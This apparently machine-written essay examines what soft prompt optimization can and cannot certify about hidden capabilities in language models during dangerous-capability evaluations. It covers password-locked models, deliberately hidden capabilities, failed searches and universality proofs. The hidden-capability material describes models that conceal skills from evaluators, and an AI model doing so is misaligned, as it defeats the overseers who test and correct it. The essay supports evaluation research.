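# What soft prompt optimization can and cannot certify about hidden model capabilities

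## Soft prompts, fine-tuning and what counts as a hidden capability

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that steers a language model much as a written instruction would. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, finds the vectors while the model's parameters stay fixed. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) proposed the method as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks.

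People who test models for dangerous capabilities want to know what a model would do under the best possible prompt, but no team can write every prompt by hand. A handwritten prompt that works proves that the capability exists, but *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) points out that a failed one leaves open whether another prompt would have succeeded. Soft prompt optimization automatically searches a far larger space of prompts, which might make failure more informative. How much more depends on what the search covers and on what it means for a model to have a capability that nobody has yet seen it use.

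### Tokens, embeddings and the search for a soft prompt

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the embedding matrix and the layers are the model's weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. When researchers say the weights are frozen, they mean that they optimize something else, here the prompt, and keep the weights fixed.

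*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents sixteen models released for research. In the smallest, Pythia-70m, each embedding is a list of 512 numbers. A text prompt can only use lists that are already in the model's embedding table, while a soft prompt can use any list of 512 numbers, the vast majority of which correspond to no token.

1. Choose a length, say 20 vectors, and give the vectors starting values. These can be random numbers or the embeddings of real words.
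2. Attach the vectors to the embedded text of a training example and run the model on the whole sequence.
3. Compare the model's prediction with the target answer and compute a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct tokens.
4. Send the error back through the layers to obtain the gradient, which gives, for each number in the prompt, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly.
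5. Move the prompt's numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leave every weight as it is, and repeat with the next examples.

Training a soft prompt requires backpropagating through every layer, so the experimenter needs access to all the weights, even though none of them change. Nordby counts this as an advantage because outsiders with only a text interface cannot use the technique as an attack. The finished prompt is a single set of vectors, used with every test question.

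Training a soft prompt involves many choices. By default, Lester and colleagues trained prompts of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each step) of 0.3. Lester and Constant (2022) say in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* that this large learning rate is important for good results. Nordby used 0.001 throughout and concedes that the shared settings do not suit every model and task equally well. The two projects used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how many choices a result like "the search found nothing" depends on.

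### How soft prompts differ from prefix-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Soft prompts fall between writing an instruction and retraining the whole network. The most closely related method is prefix-tuning. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, also froze the model and trained a sequence of "virtual tokens", but they set trained vectors at every layer. With a soft prompt, the experimenter controls only the input, and each later layer receives whatever the previous layer computed at the prompt's positions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that in prefix-tuning, each layer discards the results at those positions and receives a fresh set of trained vectors. The number of extra parameters is the number of layers times the prefix length times the vector dimension.

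*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) changes the weights themselves by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix W₀, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank r, which limits how complicated the change can be. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, whereas a rank-4 change to it takes 4 × (512 + 512) = 4,096 numbers. Full fine-tuning has no such limit and updates all the weights.

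Pythia-70m has six layers and 18,915,328 weights outside its embedding tables, which makes the sizes easy to work out.

| Method | What changes | Trained numbers in Pythia-70m | Share of non-embedding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt, 64 tokens | the choice of 64 vocabulary entries | none | none |
| Soft prompt, 64 vectors | the input vectors | 32,768 | 0.17% |
| LoRA, rank 4, on two attention matrices per layer | a low-rank addition to 12 matrices | 49,152 | 0.26% |
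| Prefix-tuning, 64 positions | vectors at all six layers | 196,608 | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 18,915,328, plus the embedding tables | 100% |

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much a method can change a model's behavior. LoRA at rank 2 would train 24,576 parameters, fewer than the soft prompt, yet it changes the function the network applies to every token, whereas a soft prompt only adds input to a fixed function. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA on all the weight matrices approaches full fine-tuning as the rank grows, while prefix methods with more parameters only approach a model that cannot take long inputs.

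Nordby favors soft prompts because they are weaker than methods that intervene inside the network. Those methods may introduce capabilities that the original model lacked, so an evaluator who wants to know what input alone can bring out should avoid them. Nordby rejects both LoRA and prefix-tuning for this reason.

The term "fine-tuning" is used loosely. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists a soft prompt among the things that fine-tuning can optimize, and some theorists even call ordinary prompting "context-based fine-tuning". The narrower sense, further training that changes the weights, is more useful because it distinguishes fine-tuning from methods that change only the model's input. Elicitation covers any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can.

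### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that does well with it has shown only that it can look words up. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator when some prompt elicits it but the evaluator does not know which one.

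The condition on reasonable prompts is hard to apply to soft prompts, because nobody can read 32,768 numbers and see whether they contain a dictionary. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi construct a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) in which a single soft vector acts as a lookup table and fixes the response to every possible one-token question. Success with a soft prompt therefore shows that the behaviour is reachable, meaning that some soft prompt of the stated length produces it. This is a weaker finding than possession. Testing on held-out questions helps a good deal. If the training examples cover one set of French words and the model then translates words outside that set, a dictionary inside the prompt is no longer a plausible explanation.

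Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal and say that it covers capabilities a user could exploit through an interface or a misaligned model could draw on, but not those that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more formal definition, under which a capability is present when the model's average score, over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts, stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings. By that definition, a skill that only one odd prompt in a million brings out is not present, though the paper has a separate label, "latent", for behaviour that prompting or steering can elicit, and reserves "absent" for what only training can supply. For dangerous capabilities, whether any single prompt elicits the behaviour seems the better test, since a determined user needs only one.

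Fine-tuning may raise a model's score by surfacing a skill it already had or by teaching it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe that performance before training can be identical in both cases, and they propose to distinguish them by how much information training adds to the model. For each training example, in order, their measure takes the number of bits the model needs to encode the correct answer when it first sees the example, then subtracts the average number the finished model needs for a new example. The sum of these differences is the excess. If five successive answers take 8, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode and the finished model needs 1 bit per answer, the excess is 7 + 1 = 8 bits. Random labels give a figure near zero, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

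*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from one example. This supports distinguishing hidden capabilities from absent ones and gives a way to measure the difference. The measure is of little help after a failed search, though, because it describes training that worked, and there is nothing to add up if performance never rises.

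### Every text prompt is also a soft prompt

The main theoretical reason to care about a failed soft prompt search is a containment. Take any text prompt of k tokens and look up its embeddings. The result is a sequence of k vectors, and a sequence of k vectors is a soft prompt. The model's layers receive the same input in both cases and produce the same output. So for any fixed model, set of questions and loss,

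lowest loss over all soft prompts of length k ≤ lowest loss over all text prompts of length k.

The same holds for accuracy, with the inequality reversed. Petrov and colleagues note that every token prompt is also a soft prompt, and that every soft prompt is also a prefix, because the experimenter can set the deeper vectors to whatever the model would have computed at those positions. Neither converse is true. They also tested how many more outputs a soft prompt can produce in practice. Trying each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different completions. Varying one soft vector gave 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and they had not exhausted the possibilities.

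A proof that no soft prompt of length 64 gets Pythia-70m above some score would also show that no text prompt of 64 tokens in the same position can. Such a proof would be a certificate, because it would rule out the behaviour for every prompt in a stated set, including those nobody had tried.

However, the inequality applies to the true minimum, and gradient descent may return something much worse. An evaluator can recover a little of the guarantee by starting the search at the embeddings of the best known text prompt and keeping the best result along the way. The outcome then cannot be worse than the starting prompt on the examples used to compare them. The search can still miss a capability that is hidden because the evaluator does not know the prompt that elicits it.

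Even a perfect search would leave out many text prompts, most obviously long ones. When Lester and colleagues compared methods, they assumed that a text prompt with worked examples has between 500 and 2,000 tokens, and a result about 64 vectors does not bound what such a prompt can do. Shorter text prompts are not automatically covered either, because padding a ten-token prompt to 64 vectors requires 54 more vectors that do no harm, and the argument does not guarantee that such vectors exist. Position also matters, since an instruction placed after the question is a different input from the same instruction placed before it.

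Real users also hold conversations in which each message responds to the model's last answer, and they connect models to search engines, code interpreters and scaffolds (software that runs the model in a loop). All of this adds text to the context during the task, and no prompt fixed in advance contains that text. Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it does not help estimate the gains from tools and scaffolds.

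A soft prompt is usually shared across all questions, whereas a person can write a new text prompt for each. If one prompt works only for question A and another only for question B, a user who matches prompt to question gets both right, while a shared prompt gets only one right unless some third prompt works for both. In general, the best average score with one shared prompt can never exceed the average of the best scores with separate prompts, and it may fall well short. A shared soft prompt can therefore lose to question-by-question text prompts of the same length, even though every such text prompt is also a possible soft prompt. Nordby's conditional soft prompts partly close this gap. A small network computes the prompt vectors from facts about the task, such as the ratings of two chess players. Optimizing a separate soft prompt for each question would close the gap fully, but the search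 would then have the answer as its target and could write it into the prompt, making the prompts a dictionary of answers.

### Why a search may come back empty

A null result, meaning a search that ends without producing the target behaviour, has at least four possible causes, only one of which concerns what the model can be prompted to do.

The search itself may have failed. Lester and colleagues found large differences between starting points in their smaller models, with random numbers doing worse than word embeddings, though the differences vanished in the largest model. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, relays a finding that prefix-tuning is more sensitive to its starting values than prompts made of real words when data are scarce. Hu and colleagues describe prefix-tuning as difficult to optimize and report that its performance rises and falls as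 the number of trained parameters grows. They suspect that a long prefix also takes up room the model needs for the task, but we would expect an unreliable optimizer to produce an erratic curve too. Nordby warns that some settings exploit the model better than others and that the result may depend on the training path.

A search may also fail because the prompt was too short. In most of the models that Lester and colleagues tested, using more than one vector was critical to good performance, while using more than 20 added little. An evaluator can check for this cause by repeating the search with longer prompts. Nordby uses the same method to measure how many vectors a behaviour takes.

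The training examples or the loss may have been unsuitable. Cross-entropy rewards the exact wording of the target, so it can push the prompt away from correct answers that are worded differently. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that models do better on some tasks with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations. If so, a prompt trained on those demonstrations would understate the model's capability. The remaining cause is that no soft prompt of that length produces the behaviour in that model.

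The original experiments show how hard these are to separate. T5, a family of Google models in five sizes, learned by filling gaps in text, and every answer in training began with a special marker for the gap. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for T5 with only this training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the three middle sizes did worse than the smallest. On many tasks they never learned to output a valid answer and scored 0%, often copying part of the question or returning an empty string.

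Three runs at each size agreed closely, so bad luck does not explain this, but all three used the same recipe, which could still be the cause. Adding the marker to the front of every target answer made little difference, so the form of the target was not the main problem either. Soft prompts did work reliably at every size after the model's weights were trained further on ordinary text, for up to a tenth as many steps as the original training.

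Ordinary fine-tuning of the original gap-filling models on the same tasks had also given strong results. The middle-sized models needed only a modest amount of training to do the tasks well, though a reader who saw only the zero scores could easily have concluded that they were incapable of them. Nobody knows whether some undiscovered soft prompt would have worked on the original weights.

### No text prompt, no soft prompt, no small weight change

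A null result can tempt readers to draw three conclusions that are easily confused: that no text prompt produces the behaviour, that no soft prompt does, and, most ambitiously, that no small change to the weights does. To be definite, the claims about prompts must specify a maximum length, and the claim about weights must specify a maximum rank, size or amount of training data.

Every text prompt of length k is equivalent to some soft prompt of length k, so if no soft prompt of that length works, no text prompt of that length works in the same position on the same questions. The converse does not hold, because a soft prompt can produce outputs that no text prompt of its length can, as the LLaMA-7B count suggests. An evaluator could therefore find a soft prompt that produces a dangerous behaviour in a model that is safe against any text a user can type.

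No such inequality connects prompts to weight changes. With the T5 models, fine-tuning succeeded where the soft prompt search had failed, and *The Elicitation Game*, which compared elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden capabilities, found a code-writing task on which only fine-tuning worked. Conversely, engineers can often train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, a technique Xiao and Zhu call context distillation. This suggests that if a prompt can produce a behaviour, some weight change usually can too. But this is an observation about practice, and it doesn't establish how small the weight change can be.

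*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The 64-vector soft prompt for Pythia-70m has 32,768 trainable numbers. Someone with the weights could instead train a similar number of parameters inside the network, or a hundredth as many. A failed soft prompt search gives no assurance about the result.

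## Proofs that a soft prompt can produce almost any behaviour

If the right soft prompt could make any frozen model do anything, failing to find one would only show that the search was inadequate. Several theorems come close to proving this for particular transformers. They differ in which transformer they cover and how long the prompt must be, and those details determine what each theorem implies for a model someone wants to test.

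### A lookup table inside one vector

The simplest proof is the lookup-table construction by Petrov and colleagues, in which a single soft vector, placed before the user's token, determines the model's one-token answer. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the experimenter wants the model to answer tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 with tokens 3, 1, 4 and 2, respectively. Dividing each answer's number by four, the size of the vocabulary, gives the soft prompt (3/4, 1/4, 1, 1/2).

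The transformer has one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by three simple layers. If the user types token 3, the computation runs as follows.

1. One half of the attention layer copies the soft prompt. The other half copies the user's token, which the embedding table represents as (0, 0, 1, 0). The layer adds the two and gets (3/4, 1/4, 2, 1/2).
2. The next layer subtracts 1 from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0, 0, 1, 0). Only the entry that the user's token points to can survive, because no entry of the soft prompt is larger than 1.
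3. Another layer adds up the entries and gets 1.
4. The last layer gives token i the score (2a − 1)x + 1/4 − a², where x is the sum from step 3 and a = i/4. This score is highest for the token whose a is closest to x. Here token 4 wins with 0.25, ahead of token 3 with about 0.19.

(The paper prints the last layer with each a one step lower, which fits a companion construction that takes no user input. The version here matches the way the vector stores the map.)

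There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one of four answers to each of four tokens, and each assignment corresponds to one soft vector. A single text token in the same position can take only four values, so it can select at most four of the 256 assignments, regardless of the transformer's design.

The same idea extends to longer answers, with one soft vector for each token of the answer. For questions of two tokens, Petrov and colleagues encode a whole table in each entry of the vector. With a vocabulary of four tokens, each entry needs 256 possible values, and the four entries together select one of about 4.3 billion maps. With LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each entry would need 32,000 to the power of 32,000 possible values. Storing one entry would take about 480,000 bits, while computers usually use 16 or 32. The proof is correct, but it relies on real numbers having unlimited precision.

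Petrov and colleagues don't expect trained models to behave like this, because they are trained on ordinary tokens, which wouldn't teach them to read tables out of strange vectors. They also point out that anyone who already had the table wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

### One transformer with a prompt for every function

A lookup table covers a finite list of questions. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a more general result about functions that take a sequence of vectors and return another of the same shape. They require the functions to be L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most L times as much. Their universality theorem says:

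For every error ε > 0, there is a single transformer that can approximate any L-Lipschitz function to within ε, given the right soft prompt for that function. For a given ε, the same prompt length works for every such function.

The theorem is about a transformer chosen with all the functions in mind, which then needs only a new prompt to approximate each one. It doesn't hold for every transformer, so an evaluator can't apply it to a model that somebody else trained for another purpose. The theorem also measures error as an average over all inputs, so the prompted transformer may be badly wrong on a small set of them.

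The proof first rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid. If the input and output are single numbers between 0 and 1 and the grid spacing is 1/4, there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions, as in the lookup table. Lipschitz functions change slowly, so a fine enough grid keeps the rounding error below ε/2.

Since the list of rounded functions is finite, Wang and colleagues can give each one its own prompt. They define a "meta-function" that takes a prompt and an input and returns the output of that prompt's function for the input. Then they build a transformer to compute it. Some layers do the rounding, attention layers give each combination of prompt and input a unique code, and further layers turn the code into the right output. This transformer uses an idealized form of attention that selects only the highest-scoring position. Replacing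 it with ordinary attention accounts for the remaining ε/2 of the error.

In this construction the weights contain every possible function on the grid, and the prompt selects one by its number in the list. Picking one function from the complete list takes as much information as writing out its table of answers. In the four-point example, both take 8 bits. All the information about which function to compute therefore comes from the prompt, so the function's presence in the weights does not show that the model already had the capability.

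This also explains why the prompts are so long. If the input is m vectors of d numbers and the prompt uses the same grid with spacing δ, counting the functions shows that the prompt must contain at least m(1/δ)^(dm) vectors. For two input vectors of two numbers each and a spacing of 1/4, the minimum is 512. For ten input vectors of 512 numbers each, the width of Pythia-70m's embeddings, the minimum exceeds 10^1,500 even with a spacing of 1/2.

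*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related theorem about computation instead of approximation. There exists one finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The quantifiers come in the same order as in Wang and colleagues' theorem, so this theorem is also about a transformer built for the purpose.

Text prompts of moderate length cannot do this. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, considered text prompts whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. They proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be brought to a given loss on every possible set of answers by changing only such a prompt. The four-token example shows how this kind of gap can arise, since it has 256 possible maps but only four tokens for selecting one.

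### Smaller transformers, but still enormous prompts

Wang and colleagues' transformer is very deep, but later work showed that much smaller ones are enough. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) can approximate any continuous function with a suitable prefix. They also bounded how long the prefix must be for a given precision. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in their survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, report that for functions on whole sequences, the number of layers Petrov and colleagues' construction needs grows in proportion to sequence length. They add that the proof includes no optimization or experiments, and that such a guarantee does not imply that anyone could learn the prefix in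 practice.

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one head is enough for a soft prompt to approximate functions on sequences. It also proves that the number of prompt vectors needed to memorize arbitrary data grows at least exponentially with the size of the input and with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

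In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a prompt this construction would need to memorize two question-and-answer pairs, each two tokens long. They used the vector width of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, and allowed an error of 30. That is about as large as the longest embedded vectors in BERT, so almost any output would have counted as correct. The prompt would still need more than 10^(10^640) numbers, while the universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Meyer and colleagues conclude that these purpose-built transformers do not capture how pretrained models behave.

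Smoother functions can be approximated with shorter prompts. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a small transformer that reads a description of a neural network from its prompt and runs that network, one layer after another, as it generates tokens. For a function of p variables that is β times differentiable, a prompt of order ε^(−p/(2β)) vectors is enough to approximate it to within an error of ε. With eight variables, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this length by 10,000 if β = 1, but only by 10 if β = 4.

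Nakada and colleagues also found that if they replaced one of the transformer's activation functions with a special one, a fixed number of prompt vectors was enough to reach any precision. The extra information then has to be stored in the digits of the vectors' entries, as in the two-token lookup table. The number of vectors in a prompt therefore does not by itself limit what the prompt can contain.

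### A random network that a prompt turns into a regression

In all of these proofs, the mathematician designs the weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, instead draw them at random from a normal distribution. Their untrained transformer has a single attention layer with one head. They prove that, with probability 1, such a network can approximate any Hölder function given a suitable soft prompt. A function f is Hölder if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|^α for some 0 < α ≤ 1. For α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition again, and smaller values of α allow rougher functions.

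The proof uses attention to mimic a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator. Given n "support points" xᵢ at which the function's values yᵢ are known, the method predicts the value at a new point x as a weighted average of the yᵢ. The weight of each support point is exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²), which falls with distance from x at a rate set by the bandwidth h.

An attention layer computes a weighted average too. It gives every position a score, the attention logit, and weights each position by the exponential of its logit. Hsu and Lai therefore need the logits to match the exponents in the kernel estimator. Expanding the square gives

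−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = −|x|²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h².

The term −|x|²/2h² is the same for all support points, so it cancels out of the average. What remains is a slope multiplied by x, plus a constant. The logits in this network have the same form. From each prompt vector, the frozen weights compute a slope, a constant and the value that goes into the average. The experimenter has to choose a prompt vector for each support point so that

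- the slope is xᵢ/h²,
- the constant is −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β,
- the value is yᵢ.

These equations are linear in the entries of the prompt vector, and there are two more of them than x has dimensions. They have a solution if the vector has at least that many entries and the equations are independent, which they are with probability 1 when the weights are random. If there are many solutions, Hsu and Lai take the one with the smallest entries.

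The query x also attends to itself, which adds a term that the kernel estimator doesn't have. The number β corrects for this. Adding β to the logits of the prompt vectors multiplies their weights by e^β, so a large enough β makes the query's own contribution negligible.

For example, suppose the support points −1, 0 and 1 have values 1, 3 and 2, with h = 1 and β = 10. Suppose also that the frozen weights map a vector (a, b, c) to the slope a + 2b, the constant b − c and the value a + c. Solving the equations gives one prompt vector for each support point.

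| Support point | Slope needed | Constant needed | Value needed | Prompt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 9.5 | 1 | (22, −11.5, −21) |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | (26, −13, −23) |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 2 | (22, −10.5, −20) |

For the query x = 0.5, the three logits are 9, 10 and 10. The query enters the network as (0.5, 1, 0), so its own logit is 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.25 and its own value is 0.5. The network's output is

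(1·e⁹ + 3·e¹⁰ + 2·e¹⁰ + 0.5·e^2.25) / (e⁹ + e¹⁰ + e¹⁰ + e^2.25) ≈ 2.27,

and the kernel estimator also gives 2.27. With β = 0 the query's own term would dominate and the output would be 0.85. To make the same network compute a different function, the experimenter changes the three values, solves the equations again and leaves the weights alone.

More support points give a better approximation, but each one requires a prompt vector. Hsu and Lai show that with n vectors the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. No method that learns from n noisy examples can beat this rate in general. For a Lipschitz function (α = 1) on the surface of a sphere (d = 2), reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many vectors. If d is 8, the same reduction takes about 100,000 times as many.

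The vectors also have to grow, in proportion to n^(2/(2α+d)) for a network of fixed width. For Lipschitz functions, reducing the squared error tenfold requires vectors about ten times as large, whatever the dimension. If the attention weights are random, a wider network needs smaller vectors, down to a minimum size. If the layers that encode the input and read out the answer are also random, the required vector size falls as the network widens, but rises again beyond some width.

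Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on a sphere, with noisy examples and a network 256 numbers wide. The prompts they computed from the equations did practically as well as the kernel estimator itself. When they trained the weights without a prompt, the network learned nothing useful, because an attention layer that sees a single token can only compute a linear function plus a constant. In this very small network, adding a prompt therefore helps more than any change to the weights, because it gives the attention layer more tokens to attend to.

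Hsu and Lai also trained soft prompts by gradient descent. With random attention weights and simple, fixed input and output layers, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the ones computed from the equations. When every layer was random, training produced nothing meaningful, even though the theorem guarantees that a good prompt exists and the equations still produced prompts that worked. They attribute this failure to the random weights making the logits too large for gradient methods.

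### How much a successful soft prompt reveals about the weights

The random network in Hsu and Lai's theorem is untrained, so its information about the function must come from the values yᵢ, which the experimenter wrote into the prompt. The network only averages these values. Success with a soft prompt therefore does not, on its own, show that the capability was stored in the model's weights.

Testing on held-out questions would reveal a prompt that is only a dictionary of stored answers, but it is less informative about Hsu and Lai's prompted network. Their error rate is for new points drawn at random, so the network does well even on questions whose answers are not in the prompt. It interpolates between stored answers, which works whenever similar questions have similar answers. That might be true of sorting customer reviews into positive and negative, but it is not true of translating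 unrelated words.

A better check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with prefix-tuning on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because the prefix might learn the task by itself. The randomly initialized copy scored barely better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that the much better results on the trained model depended on its trained weights. The search can also succeed on an untrained model, since *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* reports that randomly initialized transformers with trained prompts can memorize small datasets.

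The length of a prompt limits how much information it can supply. At 16 bits per number, a 64-vector soft prompt for Pythia-70m takes up 64 kilobytes, enough to store about 4,000 pairs of French and English words at 16 characters a pair. A text prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 960 bits, or 120 characters, enough for seven pairs. These are upper limits, and a real model might not be able to read such a dictionary from its prompt. But if a single soft vector, with room for 64 pairs, made a model translate thousands of words correctly, most of the vocabulary would have to come from the weights. A shorter prompt that works is therefore stronger evidence that the model already had the capability.

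Limiting the size of the vectors also helps. In the three-point example, the entries reach 26 with β = 10, but with β = 0 none is larger than 6 and the output is wrong. Hsu and Lai note that repeating the prompt vectors has the same effect as raising β, so the experimenter could make up for small vectors with a longer prompt. However, matching β = 10 would take about 22,000 copies of each of the three vectors. An evaluator who limits both the number of vectors and their size, for instance to the size of the model's ordinary token embeddings, would rule out this particular construction and make a success more informative.

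The same limits matter for null results. If a universality theorem held for a real model at the prompt lengths evaluators use, every behaviour it covered would be reachable, and no valid certificate could rule any of them out. None of these theorems shows that. Most concern weights designed for the proof, and there is no reason to expect a transformer trained on ordinary text to contain a catalogue of all functions or a device for decoding tables.

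Hsu and Lai's theorem comes closer, because it holds for almost all random weights and for trained ones, provided the equations for the prompt vectors are independent. But it applies only to their one-layer network. They leave open whether it extends to networks with many layers, several attention heads or layer normalization, a step in most language models that rescales vectors and could undo the effect of making them large. Pythia-70m has all of these features, so the theorem does not show which behaviours a soft prompt can produce in it.

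## Proofs that some behaviours are out of reach of every soft prompt

Several papers prove that a network's fixed weights can make a behaviour impossible for any soft prompt to elicit, whereas the universality theorems show what a soft prompt can do in a suitable network. A proof of this kind for a real model and a dangerous behaviour would certify that no soft prompt can elicit that behaviour from the model. The existing proofs fall short of this in different ways, depending on how many layers they cover, whether they require an exact fit, and whether they limit the size of the prompt vectors.

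### A prefix leaves the ratios of attention unchanged

Like the attention layer in Hsu and Lai's network, an attention head weights positions in proportion to their exponentiated scores, and the weights add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average "value vectors", which are the vectors at those positions multiplied by a fixed matrix.

Suppose a token attends to two tokens of the ordinary input with exponentiated scores of 8 and 2, so their shares of the attention are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding one trained vector in front of the input, with an exponentiated score of 10, raises the sum of the scores from 10 to 20. The vector gets half of the attention, and the two tokens' shares fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The first token still gets four times as much attention as the second.

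Petrov and colleagues show that this always happens. The prefix adds a term to the sum but doesn't touch the other scores, so if it takes a share a, every token keeps 1 − a times its old share. If t is the old output of the head and v is the prefix's value vector, then

new output = a·v + (1 − a)·t.

The vector v is the same for every input. The input only affects how far the output moves towards it.

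For example, suppose the experimenter wants to reverse the shares to 0.2 and 0.8. If the two tokens have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the old output is (0.8, 0.2) and the desired one is (0.2, 0.8). A prefix that has the value vector (−0.4, 1.4) and receives half of the attention produces the desired output. But if a second input has tokens with the same scores and swapped value vectors, the old output is (0.2, 0.8) and the same prefix produces (−0.1, 1.1) instead of the desired (0.8, 0.2).

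No other prefix can get both inputs right. Without a prefix, the two outputs differ by (0.6, −0.6). A prefix multiplies this difference by 1 − a, which is positive, but reversing the shares requires multiplying it by −1. The same is true of a longer prefix, with a as its total share. A weight change can reverse the shares. Flipping the sign of the matrix that produces the scores turns 8 and 2 into 1/8 and 1/2, so the shares become 0.2 and 0.8 for both inputs.

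This result is exact and holds for prefixes of any length and size, so it also covers text prompts and soft prompts. However, it applies only to a single layer whose other inputs stay the same, which in practice means a model's first layer. Petrov and colleagues checked it on one first-layer head of LLaMA with one test sequence. After they removed the prefix's share of the attention and rescaled the rest, the attention pattern matched the original, and the head's outputs matched the formula.

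A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, because the split of attention among the prefix vectors may differ between inputs. Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on GPT-2 to recognize emotions, and the split was almost the same for every input in the first layer, though it varied more in some other layers. They suspect that each vector must both attract attention and move the output in a useful direction, and that these requirements conflict.

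### The limit loosens in deeper layers

The second layer receives outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so its scores change. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The score that position i gives to position j is a product of their two vectors, with a fixed matrix H in the middle. Substituting the shifted outputs gives four terms:

score = aᵢaⱼ·vᵀHv + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ·tᵢᵀHv + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)·vᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)·tᵢᵀHtⱼ.

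The last term is the old score, scaled down. The third term depends on the token at position j, so it can raise one token's score more than another's. Suppose the old shares are again 0.8 and 0.2, from scores of 2.08 and 0.69, and the prefix took half of the attention at every position in the first layer. The last term is then a quarter of the old score, 0.52 for the first token and 0.17 for the second. If the third term adds 2 to the second token's score and nothing to the first, their shares become 0.16 and 0.84, so the prefix has reversed the pattern in the second layer.

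A prefix still can't do everything a weight change can. Apart from the scaling factors, each new term depends on the content at only one position. A prefix can make every position attend more to a certain kind of token, but a rule such as "attend to tokens that match this one" depends on the content at two positions. Fine-tuning can install such a rule by changing H.

Petrov and colleagues don't prove that the limit holds for real models, which have many more layers with nonlinear steps between them. They do show that it must hold in an extreme case, where a frozen layer multiplies everything by zero, because all information about the input is then lost and no prefix can bring it back. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer. Otherwise, their argument for deep networks relies on the structure of the computation and on small experiments. In one experiment, a network trained to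 sort numbers in ascending order could learn to sort them in descending order by fine-tuning but not from a prefix. They leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

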